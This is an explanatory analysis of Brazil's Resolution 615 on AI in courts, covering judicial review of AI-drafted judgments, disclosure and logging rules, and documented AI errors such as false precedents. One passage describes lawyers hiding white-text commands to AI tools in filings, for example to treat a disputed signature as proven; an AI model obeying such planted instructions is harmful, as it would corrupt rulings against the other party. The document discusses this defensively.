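| 19 and 20 | The judge guides the tool and interprets, verifies and reviews its output |
| 19 and 20 | The judge stays fully responsible for the decision and the information in it |
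| 32 | Users can examine the content, the data and the methods behind it, and can correct or reject the result |
| 33 | A competent authority always reviews the AI's proposal and issues the final decision |
| 34 | The competent judge can change any output |

The resolution doesn't define guidance, interpretation, verification or review. Suppose a tool drafts a judgment ordering a health insurer to pay for a patient's knee surgery. Guidance would mean telling the tool how to decide the case. Interpretation would mean working out what the draft claims, for example that the contract covers the surgery. Verification would mean finding the clause in the contract that supports that claim. Review would mean deciding whether to keep, change or reject the text.

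The judge is responsible for the information in the decision as well as the outcome. If the patient deserves to win but the draft relies on a precedent that doesn't exist, a judge who signs it answers for the false citation even though the result is right.

If a court develops the tool itself, the duty to review comes from Articles 33 and 34 instead of the more detailed Articles 19 and 20. The difference probably matters little, because a judge who signs a decision is responsible for it regardless of who wrote it.

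The right to see the basis for an output is only useful if the tool presents that basis well. For a draft judgment, the best form is a page reference after each statement about the case, which a judge can check in seconds. An explanation of the tool's reasoning would be less useful, because a language model's explanation doesn't necessarily match how it reached the answer, according to research cited in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026).

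### The exception for auxiliary tools

Article 2 makes human participation and supervision at every stage a founding principle, but it exempts auxiliary AI tools that increase efficiency, automate purely accessory or procedural services, and support decisions. Almost every court tool fits that description. Article 19 also treats language models as support for decisions, so a court could argue that nobody has to supervise a drafting tool.

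That argument is weak because the articles on judicial decisions require review and contain no such exception. The exemption makes more sense for individual steps inside a tool. A program that splits a scanned file into documents could run without a person approving each split, but the judge would still have to review a judgment based on that file.

In *Inteligência artificial e Poder Judiciário*, Fernandes and Fachin (2025) read Article 2 as requiring supervision at every stage and don't discuss the exception. They rely more on Article 32, which bars AI systems from ever replacing the user's final authority, and conclude that AI cannot replace judges. This is right about formal authority, but a judge who keeps the final say can still sign drafts without reading them.

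### How thorough, by whom and with what proof

The resolution requires "verification", so a judge must at least compare the draft with something else, such as the case file or the text of a precedent. Reading the draft alone can only show whether it is clear and consistent. The resolution doesn't specify how much to compare, but Article 3 ties supervision to risk, so a judge can reasonably spend less time on an order scheduling a hearing than on a judgment that ends someone's pension.

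It is also unclear how much of the work clerks may do. Articles 19 and 20 require review "by the judge", and CNJ's Portuguese preamble calls for review and intervention "da magistratura" (by judges). But Article 32 protects the authority of "internal users", who include staff, and the low-risk list lets any responsible person do the final review of a transcript. The best reading is that a clerk may check the facts and citations to help the judge, but the judge must still examine the draft personally, even if the clerk reports no problems.

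The hardest of these problems is proving that the judge reviewed the draft. A court's internal system must record that someone used generative AI to help draft a decision, but that record doesn't show what the judge did with the draft. For high-risk tools, Article 13 also requires a record of the degree of human supervision, but a court could reduce that record to a checkbox marked "reviewed".

The Minas Gerais court's tool stores the prompts, so an inspector could see whether the judge gave the tool a ruling before asking for the text. Comparing the draft with the signed decision would show what the judge changed, although a careful judge may leave a good draft unchanged. Signing two minutes after receiving a draft based on a 300-page file would be stronger evidence of inadequate review.

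A court could also test its review process by inserting known errors, such as a wrong date or a misquoted precedent, into drafts for closed cases and counting how many its judges and clerks find. This would show whether the court's usual way of reviewing drafts works, though it wouldn't prove that a particular judge had read a particular file.

The CNJ warned in *Nota Técnica 0004183-33.2026.2.00.0000*, approved in June 2026, that without source references, logs and training, human review may become a formality.

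### Deciding before or after seeing the draft

The two São Paulo judges who described their routines to Galf differ on when to use AI. Madeira Dezem decides the case first and firmly opposes discussing the merits with AI before then, because he thinks it biases the judge. In repetitive cases, Corcioli Filho sometimes has AI write a draft first and checks it afterwards.

Research on judges gives some support to Madeira Dezem's concern. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of work on AI and judicial decisions, lists several studies of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number or proposal already seen. For example, a judge who would have awarded a patient 5,000 reais might settle on 8,000 after reading a draft that proposes 10,000. The review lists these studies as a baseline for unaided human judgment, so they are only indirect evidence about AI drafts.

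It also lists studies of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for a view one already holds. Judges who decide before seeing the draft face this risk. If Madeira Dezem has decided for the patient, he may be too quick to accept a draft that agrees with him.

Having the judge decide before the AI drafts therefore protects the outcome better than the reasons. A model told to justify a ruling for the patient may leave out the contract clause that most helps the insurer. A judge writing the reasons without AI may notice that clause and change the ruling, but a judge who receives a finished draft loses that check. Madeira Dezem's review of the finished text is therefore still necessary.

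Reviewing an AI draft works best when the judge has already settled the legal question and the result depends on a few facts that are easy to look up. In a suit over a bank fee, for example, someone can check the date and amount of the charge on a statement. Review works badly when two witnesses contradict each other, because the judge reads one version of events in the draft before hearing the other.

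Deciding first is also legally safer, because a draft that follows the judge's ruling is easier to defend as low-risk.

An office could get much of the benefit of both routines by using the tool in two stages. The tool would first produce a neutral report of the claims, defences and evidence, with page references. The judge would then check the main documents and write a short ruling, such as "surgery covered, no moral damages", before the tool drafted the judgment. The report could still influence the judge through what it leaves out, but it wouldn't recommend an outcome.

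### How often people accept a wrong AI answer

Worledge and colleagues worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County to test an AI assistant for default judgments, which courts issue against defendants who don't respond. In the test cases, companies that buy unpaid debts were suing to collect them. The assistant searched each file for evidence on seven legal requirements, such as whether the company had sued within the time limit. For each requirement, it recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quoted the passages it relied on. Software first confirmed that these passages appeared in the original documents.

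The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student received 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each. The researchers then compared the answers from 204 case reviews in each group with the labels that a majority of trained annotators had chosen.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with AI | AI alone |
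|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

On average, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 12.8 seconds, or 26%. Students caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that students working alone got right.

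Students using the AI assistant must also have rejected some of its correct recommendations, because they were less accurate than the assistant alone at judging whether the amount requested matched the complaint.

Most files met the requirements, so overall accuracy can be high even when people miss real defects. In 18 reviews the company had asked for more than it was entitled to. Students with AI caught 94% of these, against 61% for those without it. Students with AI caught slightly fewer defects in the debtor's address, 63% against 68%, a difference of one case out of 19. Both groups missed half of the six defects in the chain of owners. These numbers are too small to show which kinds of defect AI makes people miss.

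The results are encouraging, but a draft judgment is harder to check than seven yes-or-no answers with verified quotations. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while explanations that cited checkable evidence could reduce this effect. A fluent draft without page references is closer to a free-form explanation. They also describe a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, in which highlighting passages in legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

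The students also had better conditions than the court's attorneys. They had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while the attorneys have no standard checklist and spend about four minutes. Rushed review is a weak safeguard even without the assistant. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court had not rejected any of them for those defects.

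### How much time a judge has

Brazilian judges closed an average of 2,389 cases each in 2024, according to CNJ's *Sumário Executivo Justiça em Números 2025* (2025). Dividing a judge's annual working hours by that number gives a rough estimate of the time available for each decision.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 250 working days of eight hours | 120,000 minutes a year |
| Divided by 2,389 closed cases | 50 minutes per case |
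| Divided by 2.1 judgments and decisions per closed case | About 23 minutes per decision |

A European judge closes 252 cases a year in the same comparison, which would leave almost eight hours for each, though cases may be counted differently in the two figures.

The figure of 2.1 decisions per closed case comes from one state court, in Bahia. Its statistical report (TJBA, 2026) lists 2,354,264 judgments and decisions and 1,100,173 closed cases for January to June 2026. The ratio seems to be lower in Rio de Janeiro. Corrêa (2026), in *Justiça do Rio julgou mais de 1 milhão de processos*, reports over 1.5 million judgments in more than a million cases in the same six months. A ratio of 1.5 would give about 33 minutes per decision.

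The 23-minute estimate is probably too high for a typical working day. The calculation leaves only about 11 weekdays a year for holidays and vacation, and it assumes that judges only decide cases. If hearings and office management take half their time, about 12 minutes remain. The 2024 figure may also be out of date, since Nogueira (2026), in *Judiciário brasileiro alcança recorde de produtividade em 2025*, reports that productivity reached a record in 2025.

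But the average includes many cases that need little thought, such as stalled tax collection suits, so judges can spend longer on the difficult ones.

The Los Angeles study gives a rough idea of how long checking takes. Its trained annotators took an average of 14.1 minutes to apply the seven requirements to a file of about 55 pages. At that pace, a 100-page file would take 26 minutes and a 600-page file more than two and a half hours. A judge with 23 minutes would run out of time after about 90 pages, and one with 12 minutes after about 45. Long files often contain notices and duplicates that a reader can skip, so the real times may be shorter. But the annotators were answering set questions, and checking the reasoning in a judgment could easily take longer.

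The average judge cannot personally compare every draft with the whole file. This was already true when clerks wrote all the drafts, but a clerk who writes a draft without AI has to read at least some of the file. If a clerk has an AI tool write the draft and the judge only skims the result, it is possible that nobody has read the file.

An adviser in a state trial court told Galf, on condition of anonymity, that a colleague's output rose sharply after he started using AI, but the extra work came with errors and their superior wasn't reviewing it attentively. Fabiana Alves Rodrigues, the federal judge who encourages her staff to avoid AI, says working by hand is easier in her court because its cases are complex but not so numerous. Judges with thousands of repetitive suits don't have the option of working by hand.

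Courts can make time to check drafts by deciding in advance how to use the time AI saves. If a tool cuts a two-hour drafting job to ten minutes, a court could reserve 30 minutes for checking and still save 80. If it uses all the saved time to produce more judgments, review will be the first part of the work to get worse.

### A procedure for checking the draft

The Rio de Janeiro judges' school published the most practical advice so far in its November 2026 manual. Cláudio dell'Orto, an appellate judge who heads the school, wrote it with Walter Aranha Capanema, a professor. The manual doesn't bind judges. According to Queiroz, it divides the use of AI in a judge's office into six stages and requires people to check the results, preserve the sources and identify contradictory information.

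An office could turn the manual's warnings into the following check, shown here for the draft about knee surgery:

1. Compare the names of the parties, witnesses and doctors with the file. The manual warns about information from other cases, and the adviser who spoke to Galf had seen a judgment that named witnesses who were never part of the case.
2. Find the page behind each important fact and note whether a party alleged it, the other side admitted it or the evidence proved it. "The insurer refused the surgery on 12 March" may come only from the patient's petition. The manual warns against letting AI turn allegations into proven facts or choose which version should prevail.
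3. Compare quoted testimony with the recording, then check every amount, date, deadline and condition. A tool that polishes the text might change "ten days" to "ten working days" and give the insurer extra time.
4. List the patient's claims and the insurer's defences, and tick off the ones the draft answers. If the patient also asked for moral damages and the draft doesn't mention them, it is incomplete.
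5. Open every statute and precedent at its original source. Confirm that it exists, then read enough to see whether it supports the argument. A real precedent about dental treatment may not help a patient who needs knee surgery.
6. Compare the final order with the reasons. If the reasons conclude that the contract excludes an imported implant, the order shouldn't make the insurer pay for it.

A clerk, preferably not the one who wrote the prompt, could do most of the first five steps. The judge should do the sixth and personally check the facts and precedents that the outcome depends on. In the surgery case, these might be the contract clause, the medical report, the refusal letter and one precedent. A judge could probably read all four in the time available if the draft gave page references, but finding the right pages without them could take longer than reading them.

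All these steps start from the draft, so they are better at finding false statements than missing evidence. For example, if the tool overlooked a second medical report in the file that recommends physiotherapy instead of surgery, every sentence in the draft could be accurate and the judgment could still be wrong. Someone should therefore read each side's main submission and look through the list of documents before opening the draft.

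The manual also allows the use of AI in the final review. A tool can flag omissions, contradictions, clerical errors, material from other cases and possible discriminatory bias, but it should not correct them. The judge has to verify each warning and decide what to change. This can be a useful extra check, as long as nobody treats a lack of warnings as proof that the draft is sound. A model that misread the contract while drafting may repeat the mistake in review. Worledge and colleagues suggest that people and their AI assistant may make different errors, which is a good reason to use both.

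A national standard could build on this advice. Article 19 requires the AI Committee to write and keep up to date a plain-language manual on using language models, including how to interpret results critically and correct errors. It is unconfirmed whether the Committee has published one. The manual could set a minimum standard for every judgment drafted with AI: someone in the office has opened each precedent it cites, and the judge has seen the evidence for each fact that decides the case.

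## Recording AI use and telling the parties

When a court uses AI to help write a judgment, it must record that use, but nobody has to tell the parties. Under Article 19 of Resolution 615 of the National Council of Justice (CNJ), the judge decides whether to mention the use of AI in the decision. The CNJ's March 2026 amendment left this rule unchanged.

In the preamble to *Resolução Nº 615* (2025), the CNJ wrote that using generative AI to help produce decisions requires transparency. But most of the duties that follow make AI use visible to the court itself, and few help someone find out how a judge prepared a particular judgment.

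### The log, the tag, the notice and the statement

The rules are easy to confuse because they all concern "transparency", but they produce different information for different people.

| Rule | Article | Information | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal log | 19, § 6 | Someone used generative AI to help draft a judicial act | The court and its auditors |
| Tag | 21, § 2 | An AI system generated this item | The court and its auditors |
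| List of models | 21 | Models in use, versions, Sinapses codes, date of last update | Users of the electronic case system |
| General information | 33 | How the court uses AI, and the limits of the tools | The public |
| Statement in the decision | 19, § 6, and 33, § 3 | Whatever the judge chooses to mention | Anyone who reads the decision |

The log and the tag both apply when an AI tool drafts a judgment, but the tag also covers anything else an AI system generates automatically. For example, if a classifier attaches a theme number to an appeal, the court should tag that number in its activity records even though the classifier wrote no text. Both records are for statistics, monitoring and audits, and neither is a notice to the parties.

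Courts must display the list of models on the main screen of the case system and review it at least every twelve months, or sooner after a significant change. The resolution doesn't define "significant", so a court might treat a switch to a new version of Gemini as routine maintenance, although the new version could summarise files quite differently. A lawyer looking into a judgment from March would need the list as it stood in March, but Article 21 doesn't require courts to keep old lists on display.

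Article 33 requires courts to explain to people outside the judiciary, in simple language, how they use AI in their services. Courts must also make clear that the AI's proposals are advisory and that a competent authority makes the final decision. They can give this information through notices in the case system, leaflets and guides.

The judge's discretion under Article 33 covers only AI use "in judicial decisions". If a tool groups a pensioner's appeal with 300 others before any judge has looked at it, that grouping isn't yet a decision, so the general duty to inform still applies. Courts therefore have a firmer duty on paper to tell people about sorting than about drafting, though the difference may be small in practice because a court can argue that a general guide on its website is enough.

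### One judgment, seen by four people

Suppose Osvaldo, a retiree, sues a bank that deducts loan instalments from his pension. He says he never signed the loan contract. A clerk uses the court's AI tool to summarise the 180-page file and find similar decisions. The judge reads the summary and the contract, concludes that the signature is genuine and instructs the tool to draft a judgment for the bank. She corrects two paragraphs and signs. The judgment doesn't mention AI.

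The judge may not know what the clerk asked the tool to produce. If the clerk requested "a summary of the evidence that the contract is valid", the summary could be accurate but one-sided. She has a right to examine the data and methods behind the tool's output, but she would have to think to ask for the clerk's prompt.

The court's auditors can learn more if the system records more. An entry reading "generative AI used: yes" would arguably satisfy Article 19. The auditors could count Osvaldo's case in their statistics, but they couldn't tell whether the tool had drafted the whole judgment or one paragraph. A more useful entry would include the user, the time, the task, the model version and the prompt. Auditors could then see that the clerk's request was slanted and that the judge had decided the case before the tool wrote the draft. The Minas Gerais court's tool already records much of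 this.

Osvaldo's lawyer can see in the case system that the court has a drafting tool, but not whether this judge used it. No article gives a party the right to see the log entry for their own case. Article 22 requires court AI models to comply with the Freedom of Information Act, so the lawyer could try a request under that law. The court might refuse, arguing that prompts are internal working material, like a clerk's notes. The Bar can see audit and monitoring reports, but those cover systems and may not mention Osvaldo's case.

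A journalist or researcher can consult the court's guides and the Council's public catalogue of AI tools. The AI Committee's annual report must also describe the state of generative AI in the courts. These sources could show that the tool exists and perhaps how widely courts use it, but not whether it was used in this judgment.

The judge could have told all of them more by adding a sentence such as "The court's AI tool summarised the file, searched for precedents and drafted this text from my instructions, and I checked the result." Osvaldo's lawyer would then have a good reason to compare the judgment with the file and look for evidence omitted from the summary. But the resolution prescribes no wording, so "Prepared with the assistance of AI" would also be valid, though much less helpful to the lawyer.

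### Uses that the log can miss

A court can log AI use automatically when the tool is part of its own system. If a clerk pastes a paragraph from ChatGPT into a draft, the system receives ordinary text. Article 19 makes no exception for private tools, so the court would have to monitor staff computers or ask staff to declare this use. The log is therefore likely to be most complete for the tools the court already controls best. In the Minas Gerais office where staff used ChatGPT without declaring it, the automatic record could show no AI use.

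The periodic reports to the judicial oversight office don't fill this gap, because they don't have to list the decisions in which an office used a private tool.

The recording rules also have a gap for search. The log covers generative AI that helps with drafting, so if a clerk finds five precedents with a search tool and writes the judgment unaided, the log may contain no record of the search. The tag might apply, depending on whether a list of search results counts as a generated "product". Barboza and Buss worry about these stages before drafting, and Queiroz raises the same concern about the Rio de Janeiro judges' manual.

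According to the AI Committee's minutes from December 2025, many courts also lacked their own guidelines on AI use, which CNJ identifies as a limit on transparency. Clerks who have no guidance on what counts as "using AI" can't be expected to report it consistently. One might declare a spelling correction while another doesn't declare a full draft written by AI.

Working logs would give the Council a national count of AI-assisted decisions. It is unconfirmed whether any court has published such a count, and Queiroz notes that the Rio manual contains no figures on this. The available national evidence on disclosure comes from asking judges.

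### The Council's surveys of judges

On 2 December 2026, Motta reported Council survey data in which 5.5% of judges systematically disclosed their use of AI. The survey also found that use had risen sharply. The number of judges who answered, the wording of the questions, the share who use AI and the size of the increase are unconfirmed.

CNJ's *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* (2024), which studied judges and court staff, provides the earlier baseline. According to Justen, most of those who used generative AI in judicial work did so rarely. A shift from occasional to daily use could matter more than growth in the number of users, because a judge who tried a chatbot twice in 2024 had little to disclose.

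The 5.5% is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of all judges or only of those who use AI. If it covers all judges, it includes those who never use AI and have nothing to disclose. In that case, about one user in five would disclose systematically if use were still at the 2024 level of 27%, and about one in thirteen if use were at 70%. If it covers only judges who use AI, about one user in eighteen discloses systematically. The share of users who do so is probably low on any of these readings, given how sharply use has risen.

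"Systematically" also leaves out judges who disclose only sometimes, for example when AI wrote most of a draft but not when it corrected the grammar. A judge might also inform the court but not the parties. The survey is therefore good evidence that routine disclosure is rare, but it doesn't show that 94.5% of judges hide their use of AI. It also doesn't show that they break the rules, which let judges choose whether to mention AI in the decision.

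The 5.5% is also not comparable with the 94% that Camargo reported in July, because the 94% counts judicial bodies rather than judges.

The low rate isn't surprising, because a judge who discloses AI use gives the losing party something to complain about. Even a judge who favours openness might not want to be the only one in the court who discloses. The next survey could test this explanation by asking judges why they don't disclose. It should also ask about specific tasks and private tools, and compare the answers with the logs of a few courts. If 60% of a court's judges reported using AI for drafts but the log showed only 20% doing so, the court would know that its log was missing much of the private use.

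### The mandatory declaration in Amazonas

The state court of Amazonas now requires judges, staff and other court workers to declare AI use in decisions or in steps that influence a decision's content. It previously left this to each judge. They make the declaration in Projudi, the court's electronic case system. The court's appellate judges approved the requirement in Resolution 29/2026 on 28 July.

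Waldick Júnior lists five exemptions for uses the court considers merely instrumental:

- correcting text
- formatting
- translation
- "organisational" summaries
- drafts of routine procedural orders, such as one giving a party time to respond

The exemption makes sense for spelling and formatting. Translation is riskier, because a wrong word in a foreign contract can change the result. Summaries are the hardest case. The clerk's summary of Osvaldo's file organised the material but also influenced what the judge read first. The exemption is better read as covering only summaries used to manage the office's work, such as a one-line description of each new case. Staff would then have to declare any summary the judge relies on to decide. In Osvaldo's case, they would have to declare the summary, the precedent search and the draft.

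The rule applies in stages. Within 30 days the court had to train its instructors and add the declaration to Projudi, and within 60 days it had to start offering a basic course. Declarations were to become mandatory within 90 days and the monitoring system was to be complete within 120. Counting from the day of approval, the last two deadlines fell on 26 October and 25 November 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the court met them. The schedule allowed for about a month in which people had to declare their AI use before the monitoring system was complete.

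That system is to include a live dashboard, automatic compliance reports, alerts for irregular use and periodic audits. The court will publish statistics on AI use by its judges and staff. A person who breaches the rules receives a notice with guidance the first time and a warning the second. Serious or repeated breaches can lead to disciplinary proceedings. Starting with guidance makes sense because many early omissions will be honest mistakes about what the exemptions cover.

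A personal declaration can capture AI use that an automatic log misses, such as a paragraph written with ChatGPT, but unlike the log it depends on the user's honesty. A court benefits most from having both, because it can compare them. If its drafting tool recorded 500 drafts in a month and staff declared only 300, an auditor could look for the other 200. The court can't make this comparison for private tools, so the threat of sanctions matters most there, though it is also hardest to carry out.

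It is unconfirmed whether Osvaldo would see the declaration. Projudi handles the whole case, but it can have fields that only the court sees. An internal declaration fits easily with Resolution 615, which already requires an internal record. A declaration that the parties can read would remove the choice that Article 33 gives to whoever signs the decision, and a judge facing discipline could raise that in defence. The court could reply that Article 1 protects its autonomy to adopt local solutions, but that provision is mainly about developing and governing AI tools, so the judge would have a reasonable argument.

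### Reasons for telling the parties

The Constitution requires judges to give reasons for their decisions and voids any decision without reasons. Supporters of mandatory disclosure can argue that a party is entitled to the judge's own reasons, and that nobody can tell whether they are the judge's if a model may have written them.

This argument is weaker than it seems. Clerks have long drafted judgments without being named, and if the judge has checked the text and agrees with it, the reasons are hers, whoever drafted them. The argument is much stronger when the draft came before the decision. A model can produce a plausible justification for either side, so the published reasons may explain the draft's result without being what persuaded the judge. It would then be useful to know who chose the outcome and when, which a general "AI used" label wouldn't show.

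A stronger reason for telling the parties is that they need to know about the AI's output to contest it. Osvaldo can hardly question a summary that he doesn't know exists. The Council lists contestability among its principles and defines it as the possibility of questioning and reviewing what the AI produced.

Osvaldo can still question the judgment. His lawyer can look up every precedent and compare every fact with the file without knowing who wrote the text. But lawyers have limited time, and disclosure would help them decide where to spend it. Some problems are almost impossible to suspect without disclosure. Some lawyers have hidden commands to AI tools in their court filings, and the Rio manual warns judges to identify and ignore them. If the bank's defence contained a command in white text to treat the signature as proven, Osvaldo's lawyer would have no reason to look for it unless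 he knew that an AI tool had read the file.

The present rule also allows unequal treatment. Two pensioners with identical claims can receive different information because one judge discloses using AI and the other doesn't. A bank with thousands of cases might work out which offices use AI by comparing the wording of their judgments, which a pensioner with one case can't do. A mandatory rule would reduce both differences, but only if judges obeyed it to a similar degree. If it relied entirely on self-reporting, only parties before honest judges would learn about the AI, which is roughly the position now.

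### Reasons for leaving it to the judge

Opponents of disclosure can reply that it adds nothing because the judge is fully responsible for the text anyway. The Rio manual's motto, which translates as "AI supports. The judge decides," reflects this view of responsibility. Corcioli Filho, the São Paulo judge who built AI into his office's routine, told Galf that his practice is far from blind delegation.

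He may well be right about his own office, but a party reading one of his judgments can't tell whether anyone checked the draft. A judge can also be held responsible for an error only if somebody finds it, and the losing party usually has the strongest motive to look. If the judge's responsibility were enough, the Council wouldn't have needed the internal log either.

Needless appeals are a more serious concern in a system with 75 million pending cases. An appeal that complains only that the judge used AI should fail, since Resolution 615 allows judges to use it. But lawyers would rarely appeal on that ground alone. They would add the complaint to others, or first ask the judge to clarify how the tool had contributed, and either would require a response. The risk of paying higher legal fees discourages some weak appeals, but it has less effect on people with free legal aid.

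Data from Amazonas could help show how many extra appeals would follow, if the parties can see the declarations. The court could compare the change in its appeal rate after October 2026 with the change over the same period in a similar state court that has no such rule. Comparing declared with undeclared decisions inside Amazonas would be misleading, because offices tend to use AI for repetitive cases, which may have a different appeal rate anyway. The court could also check how many of the extra appeals succeeded, since an appeal that uncovers a missed medical report or an invented precedent isn't needless.

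The last objection is that lawyers will stop reading the labels if nearly every judgment carries the words "prepared with the assistance of AI". That seems likely for a generic label, especially as more judges use these tools. It is less likely for a short note on what the AI did, because "AI corrected the spelling" and "AI proposed the outcome" call for different checks. The exemptions in Amazonas also help by keeping trivial uses out of the labels.

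This objection is hard to reconcile with the previous one, because a label that everybody ignores won't cause many appeals. People might challenge many decisions in the first year and ignore the label later, but then the problem would be temporary.

On balance, courts should tell the parties when AI has summarised evidence, selected precedents or drafted reasons, but telling them about spelling checks would achieve little. The notice would work better in the case system than in the judgment. The system could create it from the log as soon as the judge signs, listing the tool, the version and the tasks, and the judge would only need to add any private tool. Judges who disclose would no longer stand out, and nobody would have to write a statement 2,000 times a year. Prompts may reveal a judge's provisional thoughts about a case, so they could stay in the internal log unless a party gave a specific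 reason to see them.

The AI Committee can set minimum transparency standards under Article 16, but it probably couldn't introduce this notice on its own, because Article 33 leaves communication about AI in decisions to whoever signs them. The full Council would have to amend that provision. It could start with drafts of judgments on the merits, where the parties have the most at stake and the court's own tools are already required to keep a record.

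## Correcting AI errors in judgments

A party who finds an AI error in a judgment can ask the same judge to correct it or can appeal to a higher court, as with any other judicial error. Disciplining the judge is a separate matter and doesn't change the outcome of the case.

### Five documented cases

| Court and date | What went wrong | Who noticed | What happened to the decision | What happened to the judge |
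|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judge in Acre, inquiry confirmed November 2023 | False precedents | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Council inquiry, outcome unconfirmed |
| Small claims court, Federal District, annulled September 2025 | A notice that the judgment might contain AI errors | The appeals panel | Annulled and sent back | No penalty in the panel's ruling |
| State court of Minas Gerais, February 2026 | A chatbot instruction in an acquittal | Unconfirmed | The court later restored the conviction | Suspended over unrelated allegations |
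| Unnamed state trial court, reported June 2026 | Witnesses who had no part in the case | A party | Corrected | Unconfirmed |
| 2nd Civil Court of Blumenau, Santa Catarina, September 2026 | AI instructions in an order | Unconfirmed | Corrected in about three hours | Unconfirmed |

The Acre ruling wrongly attributed past decisions to the Superior Court of Justice. The Star's *Brazil judge investigated for AI errors in ruling* (2023) reports that Brazilian authorities called the investigation the first of its kind in the country. ABS-CBN's *Brazil judge under probe for AI errors in ruling* reports that the judge said a "trusted advisor" had written the text with help from AI, and that he called the result a "mere mistake". The Council gave him 15 days to explain. Under Resolution 615, which came later, a judge would still be responsible for the ruling despite the adviser's role, though that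 role might affect how serious the fault looked.

The evidence for the foreign witnesses is weaker because it comes only from the anonymous adviser who spoke to Galf. The adviser was describing errors that came with AI, but a clerk who reuses an old judgment as a template can also leave the wrong names in the new one.

The Blumenau order began with instructions to the AI tool, followed by the words "Copilot said:" and the tool's answer. *Despacho em SC usa IA com comandos antes de decisão judicial* (Pedrosa, 2026) reported it on 29 September, the day it appeared. According to *‘Não copie literalmente’* (TVBV Online, 2026), the instructions were to rely only on the case file, identify each side's arguments and evidence, answer any argument that could change the conclusion, and imitate the judge's style. The instructions were sensible, and whoever wrote them had evidently thought about invented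 content, but somebody published the order without reading its opening lines. Removing the instructions would fix only the visible problem. The court also needed to check the analysis against the case file, and it is unconfirmed whether it did.

In Minas Gerais, a panel of three appellate judges acquitted a 35-year-old man accused of raping a 12-year-old girl, and the official text of the decision included an instruction to ChatGPT. OECD's *AI Use in Judicial Decision Leads to Acquittal in Child Rape Case* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, calls the tool's role "pivotal" but describes ChatGPT as rewriting parts of the decision, a much smaller role than choosing the verdict. The Jerusalem Post reports that two judges voted to acquit because they accepted that there was a consensual relationship with the family's approval. The third dissented because the law prohibits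 any sexual act with a child under 14, regardless of consent.

Prosecutors appealed to restore the original sentence of nine years and four months, according to O Popular's *MP recorre de absolvição de réu por estupro de adolescente*. The same chamber, with a different reporting judge, then restored the conviction. It also annulled an order that one judge had issued alone, because the whole panel had to decide the prosecutors' appeal, as Particle News' *Minas Gerais appeals court reinstates conviction for rape of 12-year-old* reports. Even without the ChatGPT instruction, the acquittal would have been open to challenge because it contradicted the Criminal Code and settled case law.

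The use of ChatGPT raises a separate problem because the case was sealed. If someone pasted confidential material into a private account without anonymising or otherwise protecting it, they broke the Council's rules, even if they used the tool only to improve the grammar.

### The judgment annulled for its warning

The Federal District case began as a dispute between a customer and Banco Inter. The judgment carried a notice in large red letters stating that AI had helped to produce it, that a human had checked all the output, and that errors were still possible because the technology was at an early stage. The bank appealed, and on 5 September 2025 the appeals panel annulled the judgment on its own initiative and ordered a new one.

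TJDFT, the Federal District's court, held that judges cannot use the technology as an excuse for errors in their judgments. It also found no clear sign of human reasoning or individual attention to the evidence. The panel relied on the constitutional duty to give reasons, the Code of Civil Procedure and Resolution 615.

The panel was right that a warning cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. But any judgment may contain errors, and the panel didn't identify a false citation, a mistaken fact or an argument that the judge had ignored. Missing reasons would be a good ground for annulment if the panel had shown what was missing. Because it didn't, the ruling comes close to punishing the judge for giving the warning. The judgment might have stood if the judge had used the same tool without disclosing it, which gives other judges a reason not to disclose.

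The customer also had to wait for a new decision. Under Article 1013 of the Code of Civil Procedure, an appellate court that annuls a judgment for lack of reasons must decide the merits itself if the case is ready. The Code fills gaps in the small claims rules, so the panel could perhaps have read the evidence and decided the case itself. The panel didn't explain in its ruling why it needed to send the case back.

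An Argentine appellate court also annulled a robbery conviction because the text of the ruling revealed the use of AI. According to the AI Incident Database, the trial judge had left in a phrase offering a re-edited passage "ready to copy and paste", and the appellate judges concluded that the ruling lacked valid reasons. That phrase is stronger evidence of careless review than the notice in Brasília, because nobody would have left it there on purpose.

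### Choosing a remedy

Suppose Renato, a tenant, sues his landlord for a deposit of 4,000 reais. The landlord says he spent it on repainting. The judge rules for the landlord, citing a Superior Court of Justice decision that Renato's lawyer cannot find. In an ordinary civil case, the Code of Civil Procedure gives the lawyer these options:

| Remedy | Who decides | Time limit | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
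| Motion for clarification | The same judge | 5 working days | A correction, a missing answer or sometimes a different outcome |
| Appeal | A higher court | 15 working days | The court upholds, changes or annuls the judgment |
| Action to set aside a final judgment | A higher court | Generally 2 years after the case ends | A new decision, on narrow grounds |

A motion for clarification (*embargos de declaração*) is the quickest way to correct an obvious mistake. The Code allows it when a decision is unclear, contradicts itself, leaves something out or contains a material error, such as a wrong name or a sum that doesn't add up. A judge can also correct a material error without a motion, even after publishing the judgment.

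Challenging a false precedent takes a little more argument. Under Article 489 of the Code, a decision lacks reasons if it merely cites a precedent without identifying the grounds that decided it and showing that they fit the case. Article 1022 counts that defect as an omission, which a party can challenge with a motion for clarification. Renato's lawyer could therefore argue that the judgment has this defect because a precedent that doesn't exist has no grounds to identify. If the correction might change the result, the judge must first hear the landlord.

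The weakness of this remedy is that the judge who missed the error decides the motion. The judge might find a real precedent for the same rule and leave the result unchanged. But the motion restarts the time limit for an appeal, so Renato usually loses little by trying it first. A motion that the judge considers plainly a delaying tactic can lead to a fine.

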